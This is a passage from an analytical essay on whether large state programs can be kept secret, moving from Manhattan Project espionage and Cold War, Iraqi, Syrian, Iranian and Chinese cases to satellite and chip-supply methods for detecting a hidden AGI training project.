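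By early 1944 a Soviet agent trained as an engineer had also made contacts at the project's laboratory in Chicago. The agent appears to have been Arthur Adams, and one of his contacts the chemist Clarence Hiskey, whose case Klehr and Haynes describe in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*. The laboratory dismissed the employees involved, but the agent had already passed on a good deal of technical information. One of these employees, a reserve officer, took secret papers to a posting in northern Canada. Security officers found the papers in his baggage and had the Army move him to the Pacific.

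During the war the Army caught none of the spies at Los Alamos. Gibson (2025), in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, an article published by the laboratory, counts four:

- Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, came with the British team. He gave the Soviets a wealth of information about the bomb's design. He had also helped to develop the method used at K-25, so he could tell them about part of Oak Ridge.
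- Theodore Hall, another physicist, visited the Communist Party's New York office in October 1944. According to the Nuclear Museum, he then gave a writer for a Soviet paper a report on the Los Alamos scientists and the basic science of implosion.
- David Greenglass was an Army machinist.
- Oscar Seborer, an Army technician, went to Oak Ridge before the Army moved him to Los Alamos by December 1944. Historians confirmed that he was a spy only in 2019, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory.

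Unlike Fuchs and Hall, who were scientists who volunteered secrets, George Koval was an American-born agent of Soviet military intelligence whom the US Army drafted and sent to Oak Ridge. Compartmentalization gave little protection against him because he monitored radiation, and safety checks took him into many buildings that ordinary workers never saw.

Groves's policy did protect Hanford, however. Very few people at Oak Ridge or Hanford knew that the project had other sites, and Wellerstein calls this arguably the most successful part of the policy. The Soviets learned very little about Hanford because none of their spies worked on it.

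The project's security officers were slow to see how badly they had failed elsewhere. A page of the official history credits them with preventing "the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". The Department of Energy mistakenly left that page out when it declassified the rest of the history, and released it only after *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood 2014) noted that it was missing. The Army had been breaking up Soviet spy rings since 1943, so the *New York Times* seems to go too far in saying it had a huge blind spot about its Soviet ally. But Groves worried more about careless talk than about Soviet spies, as Shapin notes, and success at Berkeley and Chicago may have made the Army too confident about Los Alamos.

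At the Potsdam conference, two weeks before Hiroshima, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a terrible new weapon. Stalin seemed unimpressed. He had probably learned about the bomb long before Truman did. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a device similar to the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki.

### Why Germany and Japan missed it

The best evidence about Germany comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German nuclear scientists after the war in Europe and secretly recorded them. When they heard about Hiroshima, most did not believe it. Werner Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities. Otto Hahn, who had helped discover fission, said that if the Americans really had a bomb, "they have been very clever in keeping it secret".

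Wellerstein cautions that only an English translation of the transcripts survives, that the scientists may have suspected there were microphones, and that Kurt Diebner, who ran a separate part of the German program, said almost nothing. Still, the scientists could recall only scraps of information. One had received a letter in 1940 from an acquaintance who was separating isotopes at General Electric. A contact in Switzerland had once told Heisenberg of a new American heavy water plant. Heisenberg also remembered an official asking him in 1944 about a rumored American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden.

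A memo from February 1945 suggests that German intelligence knew little more than the scientists. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover reported that Germany had sent questions about atomic research through a radio station that the FBI ran but the Germans believed was run by a German agent still at large. The Germans asked where the Americans made heavy water, which laboratories used large quantities of uranium, and how those laboratories protected people from neutrons. Someone trying to build a reactor would ask these questions. Nothing in them suggests that the Germans knew Hanford already had huge graphite reactors running, and none of them concerns uranium enrichment, the main work at Oak Ridge.

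The Germans could have noticed the same gap in the journals as Flerov. Hahn remarked at Farm Hall that British and American journals had published nothing on uranium fission since January 1940, but nobody seems to have concluded in time that the Allies had a secret project. Wellerstein attributes this partly to Allied counterintelligence, which had thoroughly compromised the German spy networks, and partly to poor coordination within the German program, where what one office heard might never reach the scientists. The program's leaders also thought they were well ahead and expected the Allies to want to buy their reactor research after the war, so they had little reason to look for an American project that had overtaken them.

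Groves tried to encourage this belief. In June 1944, after the authorities had caught some German agents arriving from Portugal, his security staff wanted to use them to tell Berlin that the United States was doing nothing on atomic energy. Groves thought a smaller lie would be more convincing, so he approved a message naming some universities and researchers who had nothing to do with the project, to make American work look like a minor academic effort. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, describes the episode in a comment on Wellerstein's article. Wellerstein replied that a well-coordinated enemy should have asked what had become of Enrico Fermi, the physicist who built the first reactor.

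Japan had even less information. One of its spy rings in the United States, run by a Spaniard named Alcazar, had collapsed by early 1944, according to the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. A Japanese documentary suggests that military intelligence looked into an American bomb, concluded by 1945 that the United States was not enriching uranium, and noticed that the bomber group training to drop the weapon was behaving oddly. Wellerstein would like to see the original sources before relying on this. In March 1945 a Japanese balloon bomb hit a power line and briefly shut down all three Hanford reactors, but Japan does not appear to have aimed any of these balloons at the plant.

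### The government ends the secret

Most people learned of the project when the government chose to reveal it. On August 6, 1945, Stimson issued a statement that named the main sites and some of the scientists. Using the bomb had already revealed the most important fact, that such a weapon was possible.

On August 12 the government went much further and released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, a history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It explained the physics of chain reactions and the basic techniques for making the bomb materials, and outlined how the weapon was assembled. It had sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946, and Soviet scientists read it avidly in translation. Some American physicists learned from it what their colleagues on the project had been doing.

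Many important people opposed publishing the Smyth Report. Officials decided that each item in it was already common knowledge among specialists, bound to come out soon, or unnecessary for building a bomb. Everyone who had worked on the project also learned from the report what they could discuss and what they still had to keep secret.

### Luck or success?

Wellerstein emphasizes how lucky the project was. An enemy could have found many clues in newspapers, journals and gossip, and put them together as the Soviet Union did. On this view, Germany and Japan stayed ignorant largely because their intelligence work was poor.

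Defenders of the Army's system can reply that it met its main aim. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, secrecy was supposed to keep the Axis countries ignorant, give Germany no reason to speed up its own work, and let the Allies use the bomb with complete surprise, and it did all three. By early 1944 the project's leaders had found suspicious signs but no Axis espionage, and no later evidence suggests that they missed a successful German spy. Secrecy also didn't have to be perfect, because it had to last only until the bomb was ready.

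Both can be right, because one is about causes and the other about results. But the Soviet case makes it hard to attribute most of the result to the Army's methods. Soviet and German intelligence faced the same fences, code names and press rules, and only German intelligence failed. Groves also wanted to keep as much as possible from every other nation, and he clearly failed to do so. The first premise of the argument from precedent is that the plants' purpose stayed secret. It stayed secret from Germany, Japan and nearly all the workers, but not from the Soviet Union, the one rival state with capable spies inside the project.

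| Audience | What it knew | When |
|---|---|---|
| Most workers | Their own tasks, but not the purpose | Learned the purpose in August 1945 |
| People near the sites | That a large secret project existed | From 1943 |
| Congress | Seven members knew the purpose | From February to June 1944 |
| Parts of official Washington | That the Army was probably working on an atomic weapon | By March 1945 at the latest |
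| Newspaper readers | Scattered rumors and one detailed account of Los Alamos | From 1943; the purpose in August 1945 |
| Britain | The purpose and much of the science | From the start |
| Soviet Union | The purpose, then details of the bomb's design | From 1941; design details from 1944 |
| Germany | Scraps about heavy water and uranium research | Learned of the bomb in August 1945 |
| Japan | Very little, and possibly a mistaken conclusion that there was no enrichment | Learned of the bomb in August 1945 |

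## How other secret state programs fared

The Manhattan Project is only one case, and it had to stay secret for about three years of total war. Other governments have hidden large technical programs in peacetime, when people had less reason to keep quiet. These programs are a better test of the second premise, that a state can recreate the conditions for secrecy. Most of the well-documented cases are nuclear, probably because rival states looked hardest for those.

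### Cities left off the map

The Soviet Union built its bomb plants and weapons laboratories in ten closed cities, most of them in the Urals and western Siberia. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* describes how officials kept the cities off maps and named each after a nearby town plus a number, such as Arzamas-16. That city, now called Sarov, covered 232 square kilometers behind double fences. In a zone outside the fences, visitors could not stay overnight or pick mushrooms.

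Secrecy also influenced where the plants were built. In November 1945 Kurchatov, the project's science director, asked the security chief Lavrenti Beria to move the first plutonium plant to a lake in the Urals. The original site would have required cooling towers, whose steam would have revealed the plant, especially in winter. The main objection was that enemy pilots could use the lake as a landmark. Kurchatov replied that the area had a great many lakes of much the same shape.

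The Soviet government controlled its workers far more tightly than Groves could. Prisoners did much of the building, and when they finished, the authorities sent them to the remote Vorkuta camps to serve out their sentences. Censors read residents' mail, and personal calls to the outside were forbidden. At first residents could leave only for work, or occasionally for medical treatment or a family emergency. They were not generally allowed out for the day until 1957. German and Austrian scientists were a weak point, because the program needed them and most would eventually go home. The government kept them away from weapons work and made them wait two years before leaving, but they still gave the West much of its early information about the program.

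By 1965 US intelligence had identified every Soviet center that produced bomb material, largely from aircraft and satellite photographs. It seems to have missed some institutes and component factories that had no distinctive features and were in ordinary cities such as Moscow.

*Mission to Birch Woods*, a CIA officer's account of using U-2 spy planes against Soviet atomic plants, describes how skilled interpreters needed months to understand a good photograph of one, because the Soviets had designed their own plants instead of copying American ones. The hope had been that such a photograph would show a plant's power use, cooling water and layout.

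Published material helped too. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt describes how a CIA colleague found a photograph of the Urals power grid's control room in a Soviet magazine in August 1958. The colleague had once run Boston's grid from a similar room, and the picture started an effort to work out the power supply to the Urals atomic plants. A month later, at a conference in Geneva, Soviet officials announced a new atomic power station "somewhere in Siberia". According to Lowenhaupt's *Somewhere in Siberia*, this became the key to understanding how the Soviet Union made plutonium.

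But American analysts had great trouble finding out what happened inside the buildings. By 1965 they had fairly accurate figures for the electricity going into the uranium plants, but they did not know how much enriched uranium the plants made per unit of power, which they needed to calculate output.

US intelligence was also wrong about the enrichment method. A centrifuge separates uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed and needs far less electricity than gaseous diffusion, the barrier method used at K-25. The Soviet Union started a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957 and had a full industrial one running by 1964. That year, US intelligence judged significant centrifuge production unlikely because the Soviet diffusion plants were so large.

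Soviet officials protected this secret even when Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the centrifuge in the Soviet Union, went home and patented the design in the West. They didn't complain, because that would have shown they were interested in centrifuges. Nikolai Sinev, the chief centrifuge designer, wrote that the concealment lasted more than 30 years. The Soviet Union therefore lost secrecy of existence for its main plants in under 20 years but kept some of its secrecy of progress until near the end of the Cold War.

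### Lanzhou and the wrong date

China had a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou, in the northwest. In April 1962, American analysts suspected what the plant was but thought it was unfinished (U.S. Department of State, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62, April 25*). By July 1963 they were surer of its purpose, but thought it probably couldn't make weapon-grade uranium before 1966, even under the most favorable conditions (U.S. Department of State, *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63, July 24*). But the plant was producing weapon-grade uranium by late 1963, according to Burr (2014), *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*.

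In the spring of 1963 U-2 photographs confirmed that China had a reactor at Baotou, which helped to mislead American analysts. They expected a plutonium bomb and based its likely date on the reactor's progress. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed that China had prepared a test site at Lop Nur. The analysts admitted that it would be odd to prepare a site with no bomb to test, but they reasoned that the Chinese might have started early because Lop Nur was extremely remote. They concluded that a test would probably come after the end of the year. In September the Soviet ambassador told an American diplomat that it could come at almost any time. The CIA still expected a later test unless China had "an undiscovered reactor".

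China tested its first atomic bomb on October 16, 1964. Samples collected by the US Air Force showed that its fuel was uranium, which startled officials in Washington, who did not know where the uranium had come from. In late November, the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that it came from Lanzhou, a plant that officials had been watching for more than two years.

China's secrecy about its nuclear progress mattered because the Kennedy administration had considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites. In April 1964 Robert Johnson, the State Department's expert on the subject, argued against an attack, mainly because he thought a Chinese bomb would not be dangerous enough to justify the political and military risks. He also warned that American intelligence was poor, so a strike could miss some installations and leave China still able to build the bomb.

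### Secret plants in inspected countries

Most countries have since joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which they promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the basic agreement, a government declares its nuclear material and plants, and the inspectors check what it has declared. A government that wants a bomb therefore has a strong incentive to make the material at an undeclared site.

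In the 1980s, Iraq secretly enriched uranium with electromagnets, as the United States had at Y-12. The Americans had given up the method for bomb production soon after the Second World War because it was inefficient, and few analysts expected another country to revive it. Inspectors uncovered the program only in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much greater powers than usual. Allison and Herzog (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the existing safeguards had largely missed the program, and that it exposed undeclared sites and foreign purchases as loopholes.

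Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group described it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds it more likely that American intelligence had told the IAEA first, though the group usually gets the credit. Iran built a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain. It declared Fordow to the IAEA in September 2009, shortly before Western governments announced the plant's existence, reportedly because Iran had learned that their intelligence agencies already knew.

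Syria built a reactor at Al Kibar, in the eastern desert, inside a plain building with no cooling towers. Israel bombed it in September 2007. Western agencies told the IAEA about the reactor only after the bombing, and the IAEA took several more years to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. In 2008, US officials released evidence that included photographs from inside the building, so the case did not depend on aerial or satellite images.

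Cover stories have worked less well on inspectors than on the people who lived near Oak Ridge. When the IAEA asked Syria about some suspicious material, Syria said it was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. Iran told the agency that there had been no activity at one site during a particular period, but commercial satellite images contradicted this.

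### How often the inspectors found out

Baker reviewed this record to see what it might teach about verifying agreements on AI. He starts from another researcher's count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the treaty as states without them: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. By his account the basic inspections missed:

- Secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.
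- Weapons research in Yugoslavia.
- Purchases abroad by South Korea.

North Korea is the exception. Soon after it accepted inspections, inspectors found that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted.

The result looks better if the measure is whether a country got the bomb. None of the seven got one while in the treaty, and North Korea left several years before it had one. Both counts are fair, but the earlier one is the relevant one for secrecy. A hidden program can fail because it is slow, its government loses interest or another country bombs it, and none of these means that inspectors would have found it.

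Since the late 1990s, many countries have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit places a government has not declared. Baker knows of no major failure under this stronger system, but he calls it nearly untested because Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons program while the protocol applied to it.

The IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries, and its ordinary procedures did not lead it to the sites in any of them. In Iran, North Korea and Syria it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it used special powers it was given after the 1991 Gulf War. Foreign spies and satellites have therefore been a greater threat to secret nuclear plants than routine inspections.

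### Weapons research behind a civilian front

The Soviet biological weapons program is a closer match for secrecy of purpose, because much of it took place in buildings with a believable civilian use. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in the early 1970s and at about the same time set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially worked on vaccines and other medical products. Biopreparat did make such products, but it also developed anthrax, plague and other diseases as weapons, on a scale that Western governments did not suspect.

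Western governments had reason to suspect a Soviet biological weapons program after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The full size of the program became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. His civilian job had given him a reason to travel to Paris, where he defected. By then Biopreparat's purpose had been hidden for about fifteen years. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and described the program in more detail.

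### A chipmaking machine in Shenzhen

A recent Chinese project is closer to AI. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines commercially, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept it from selling them to China. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a secret Shenzhen laboratory early that year by reverse-engineering the company's machines. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

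Much of the security resembled that of the Manhattan Project under Groves. One engineer received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside, he met former ASML colleagues who also had aliases, and he had instructions to use the aliases. Nobody outside was to know what the team was building, or even that its members were there. Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates the work, compartmentalized its teams. Some of its staff slept on site during the week, and those on more sensitive tasks had limited phone access.

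Other parts of the effort were easy to see. The Chinese government had openly made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal. Lin Nan, who used to head light-source technology at ASML, led a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. An institute in Changchun that helped with the optics advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. In March 2025 a photograph said to show part of a Huawei EUV machine in Dongguan circulated on social media. All About Industries reported this as an unconfirmed rumor, and it may have concerned a different machine. Reuters learned the rest from people who knew the project and published it less than a year after the prototype was complete.

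There has been little sign of a breakthrough since. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported that the prototype had still produced no chips as of August 2026. In October, WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, had confirmed, without giving a timetable, that China was developing EUV machines.

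The same month, a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source and promised to commercialize it within three to five years. The prototype performs far below what a chip factory needs. Experts doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). One of these experts, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks such announcements may be meant to persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless.

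The government aims to produce working chips with the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. The gap between these dates and the experts' forecast suggests that the project kept some of its progress secret even after its existence became known. Public boasting by other Chinese developers also makes progress harder to judge, because outsiders have to allow for exaggeration as well as concealment.

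### What gave the programs away

| Program | What stayed secret | For how long | What ended the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb-material plants | Location | Under 20 years | Mainly overhead photographs |
| Soviet centrifuges | Progress | Over 30 years | Soviet and Russian disclosures |
| Lanzhou | Progress | Until October 1964 | The bomb test |
| Iraqi enrichment | Existence and purpose | Most of the 1980s, until 1991 | Defeat in war, then inspections |
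| Biopreparat | Purpose | About 15 years | Defectors |
| Natanz and Fordow | Existence | A few years each | Foreign intelligence, and exiles at Natanz |
| Al Kibar | Purpose | About six years | Foreign intelligence |
| Shenzhen EUV machine | Existence, and part of its progress | Until December 2025 | Insiders who spoke to Reuters |

Overhead photographs worked best against large plants that had to take in power and get rid of heat. Baker says analysts can look for that heat with infrared sensors or check for roofs where snow does not build up. Photographs are much less useful for small sites. Allison and Herzog note that a state can do the final work on a weapon in small laboratories, so monitors concentrate on the production of bomb material.

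Dual-use buildings are difficult for a different reason. An analyst can see one clearly and still not know whether its purpose is civilian or military. Biopreparat's cover also lasted longer than Syria's story about hospitals because it was partly true. A visitor who asked to see vaccines could have seen some. The "demolition range" story at Oak Ridge had no such partial truth behind it and would not have survived a visit.

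Insiders were the best source on purpose and progress, but they usually spoke late, and often only once they had left the country or could expect not to be caught. The Soviet Union delayed such disclosures by closing off whole cities. China relied on false names and separate teams in Shenzhen, and its secret came out much sooner after the machine was built. One comparison cannot show that the difference in control was the cause, since reporters in 2025 also had far better ways to reach people than CIA officers had in 1950.

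### The programs nobody found

The table includes only programs that someone exposed or that governments eventually admitted to, so any program that is still secret is missing. If ten countries had run secret programs and outsiders had found seven, a historian would know only of those seven, all of them exposed. This selection problem makes secrecy look harder than it is. It also makes secrets look shorter-lived, because the longest-lasting ones may not have ended yet.

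Official inspections do not establish how many secret nuclear programs remain undetected. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol had undeclared nuclear activities. Most of these open evaluations probably reflect slow procedures, but they are not evidence that the countries had no such activities.

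Baker gives two reasons to think few nuclear programs remain undiscovered. First, a country that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know it has one. Second, when leaders or incentives change, countries often reveal programs they had hidden, as South Africa, Libya and several others did to some extent. The first reason is weaker for programs that never produced a weapon. It hardly applies to biological weapons, because a country that has signed a treaty against them gains little prestige by announcing that it has them.

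Another selection effect works in the opposite direction and could make secrecy look easier than it is. Allison and Herzog use the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between "hiding", which means building a bomb in secret, and "hedging", which means developing the technology under a legal civilian program and delaying the decision to build. They expect a government to hedge if it thinks others would detect a secret program. The countries that hid were therefore probably the ones that thought they could get away with it, and a typical government might do worse.

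It is hard to say which bias is larger. The Soviet case is a partial check, because Russian disclosures after the Cold War let historians compare what existed with what American intelligence had found. The Americans had missed component factories in large cities and a new method inside plants they already knew about, but by 1965 they had found every center that produced bomb material. If other countries' undiscovered programs are similar, most are probably small or hidden inside something outsiders can already see.

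## Can the existence and size of an AGI project be hidden?

In the argument from precedent, people can see the buildings, and a cover story hides their purpose. A large data center is much more like the Soviet bomb-material plants, which American intelligence found, than like the component factories it missed. A state might still be able to hide a training site altogether, in which case it would not need a cover story. But outsiders can now search for one by buying satellite images instead of flying a spy plane. The Federation of American Scientists' study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and some older images are free.

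### From a rooftop to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, a public database, covered 75 sites in early August 2026. The work on each site, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* outlines, goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers find a candidate through news reports, satellite images or their own earlier work.
2. They study detailed images from different dates and identify the buildings, substations, generators and cooling equipment.
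3. They compare the images with permits and with whatever the company has disclosed.
4. They count and measure the cooling units to estimate how much heat the site can remove. Since that heat comes from the electricity the chips use, this also gives an estimate of IT power, meaning the power available to the chips and other computing equipment.
5. They work out which chips the owner probably installed, given what it could get when each building opened, and convert the power into H100-equivalents.

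The second step takes some skill, because a data hall looks like any other very big building with a flat, pale roof. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a building with only trucks and loading bays visible around its edges is probably a warehouse. A data hall usually has a substation nearby, rows of identical backup generators along its walls, and either cooling towers with fans several feet across or ranks of smaller chillers. Images with a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel are sharp enough to show these. Epoch AI considers the cooling equipment the main reason outsiders can discover large sites, since the owner can't do without it.

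Power connections and permits can be just as informative. The Federation's study looks at Colossus, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, where the AI company xAI trains its models. In July 2024 the city's utility published a satellite image that marked two substations for the site, an 8-megawatt one and a future 150-megawatt one. Later images showed a third substation about as large as the second, so an analyst could guess that xAI wanted another 150 megawatts. The utility confirmed this in May 2025.

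Neighbors can also use aerial photographs and public permits to judge the size of a data center. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but photographs taken from a small plane in the spring of 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. During the Second World War, the Army could keep a picture of the K-25 uranium enrichment plant out of the newspapers. No American agency has that kind of control over photographs taken from a rented plane above Memphis, although a government could probably close the airspace over its own site and exempt the site from public permits.

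Images from different dates also show how fast a site is growing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry on a Google site in Nebraska, starts with land clearing in November 2021. The researchers judged that the first building was working by April 2024, because its roof had been complete for six months and the equipment around it had looked finished for five. They counted the third as working from the end of June 2026, after a May image showed almost no construction left. Google has cleared enough land for two more buildings, and the researchers therefore expect them to open in January and July 2028. An outsider can therefore estimate the size of a site about two years ahead.

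Developers sometimes exaggerate their progress, and images can reveal that too. In April 2025 Khazna, a company building a large data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

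### How far off the estimates are

Estimates of a data center's power capacity based on its cooling equipment are rough. An analyst can count fans but can't tell how fast they turn, and Epoch's researchers warn, according to TechSpot, that this alone can change the result by a factor of two. For Colossus, the method gave between 200 and 500 megawatts, according to the Federation of American Scientists, against a published capacity of 300. Some of Amazon's designs may not show clear signs of cooling.

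Estimating compute from power adds more error, because satellite images don't show the chips inside a building. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers who study compute, argued in late 2024 that this limits the images' usefulness. In reply, the Federation's study argues that images still give an independent check on construction and a broad estimate of capacity. That seems right, and a broad estimate is often enough to reveal that a project exists. A government could not pass off a 500-megawatt site as a 50-megawatt one, though it might succeed in claiming 300.

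The study also reports a more serious limit, which is that satellite images are much better for following a known site than for finding an unknown one. An image of the Ajman site from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards. Someone who knows what came later can recognize the start of a data center, but there must have been thousands of similar yards around the world that month. The study warns that even very large data centers may look too generic to identify unless you already know where they are. So outsiders depend heavily on news, permits and company statements to learn where to look, and a secret state project would try to suppress all of these.

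### How much of the world's compute is on the list

Published figures for Epoch AI's coverage vary, mostly because its database grew quickly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a July paper on enforcing AI agreements, says the sites Epoch AI had identified held 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. In early August, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) put the share at 27 percent, with more than 60 sites. Epoch AI's own *AI data centers* gave a figure of 44 percent across 86 sites on September 16. By November, Epoch AI covered 96 sites, which could together draw about 19.6 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads.

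TechSpot reports that 15 percent of compute is in sites that no news story or database mentions. This looks like a misreading, since 15 percent is the share of compute that Epoch had found.

Epoch looks for the largest sites and studies them one at a time, so most of the other 56 percent is probably in smaller data centers or in large ones that its researchers haven't reached yet, rather than hidden. The share Epoch has covered tripled in under a year, with no known change in how secretive the owners were. A rival government also has its own satellites, spies and intercepted messages, so it could find at least as much as a small institute can with public material.

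### The view of China

Epoch's list is mostly American, and Liang counted three Chinese sites in the top 60. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) showed how much outsiders can learn about one of those three, even though the Chinese government publishes less than the US government and Chinese companies have reasons to keep quiet.

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In the north zone, researchers saw only three cooling towers and a few small chillers on one roof, and could make out no cooling equipment on another. AI servers use far more power than ordinary servers in the same space, and so need more cooling, so the researchers concluded that the north zone probably had no powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones had dense rooftop cooling, enough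 for about 286 megawatts of IT power.

They then looked for signs that the site was operating. One image showed what appeared to be water vapor above a cooling tower, and in another the fans had colored "ghosts" around them, which suggests that they were turning. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running. From Huawei's estimated chip sales, and assuming four months between sale and installation, they calculated that the site was using about 113,000 Ascend chips. The main type has about three-quarters of the performance of an H100. They put the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000.

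That range is wide but narrow enough to answer their question. Colossus 2, a newer site in Memphis and the world's largest by compute, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. Cottier and Bye also searched the main Chinese data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

This probably means that China has no bigger site, but the evidence is weaker than it is for the United States. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Three sites the size of Horinger would hold roughly an eighth of that. The rest are presumably spread across many smaller sites, but a search of the known hubs would not find a large site that the government had deliberately put somewhere else.

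### Following the chips

The other way to look for a hidden project is to trace where the chips went. Very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and that three firms make the fast memory AI chips need. Sales records therefore cover most of the world's supply.

But sales records show who owns chips, not where they are. Of the 20.2 million chips counted, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, so some could be at hidden sites.

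Chip smuggling shows that a great deal of compute can get past a government that is trying to stop it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for years. Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally or gone missing by the end of 2025. Since most smugglers presumably don't get caught, it estimated the true total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a middle estimate of 660,000. These chips probably went to many buyers, so they are not evidence of a secret training site.

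A state that buys its own country's chips doesn't need smugglers, but it does need money and suppliers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) reported in May, citing current and former officials, that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for AI chips for American spy agencies. Epoch estimates that Google's Omaha site has cost the same amount so far, including the buildings. So a secret order large enough to fill a major data center became public, though the article didn't reveal where the chips would go.

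### The AI 2040 estimate

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has made the most detailed attempt to estimate how much compute a state could hide. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, assumes that the United States makes consistently good decisions about AI and that other countries behave as they normally would. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly, and each expects the other to cheat. A supplement on covert projects estimates how much cheating would succeed.

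Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a post by a writer who contributed some of the text, summarizes the reasoning. Most chips are in data centers so large that their owners could hardly hide them. Investigators could trace most of the others through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and similar companies. Together, these searches should locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The two governments would then move the chips to licensed data centers that each other's inspectors could enter, and put auditors in the chip factories so that no new ones went missing.

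The supplement's wording is more careful, judging by a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the group's follow-up post. According to the passage, if China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and the United States carries out its side competently, China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence of a violation. The supplement gives this range an 80 percent chance of being right. The same reader reports a middle estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which, according to a reply, doesn't yet account for the chance of detection. One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller hidden project, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, or 0.25 percent of the world's roughly 200 million.

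The blog post and the supplement seem to use different denominators. The post says that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips would be under inspection, but the supplement's percentages are shares of the world's compute. The difference matters because a small share of the world's compute could be a large part of one country's supply. Liang's figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, and 1.4 percent of that is about 620,000, or nearly a third of what China had at the end of 2025.

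The group considers 500,000 H100-equivalents tolerable because a project with so little compute would be very slow. Its best guess is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, goes six times slower with a tenth of the compute for research. The 80 percent range is 3.5 to 8 times. If the rule holds for larger gaps, which is a big assumption, a hundredth of the compute would make it 36 times slower. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group concluded that a hidden project would need more than a decade. The project could save some of that time by copying better algorithms from legal projects. To try to limit this, the scenario holds back progress in algorithms while letting compute grow.

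The paper says that many people on the team had different intuitions about covert projects, that they still have substantial uncertainty, and that more work could improve the analysis a lot. Most of the uncertainty in the sixfold figure comes from not knowing how fast software is advancing now.

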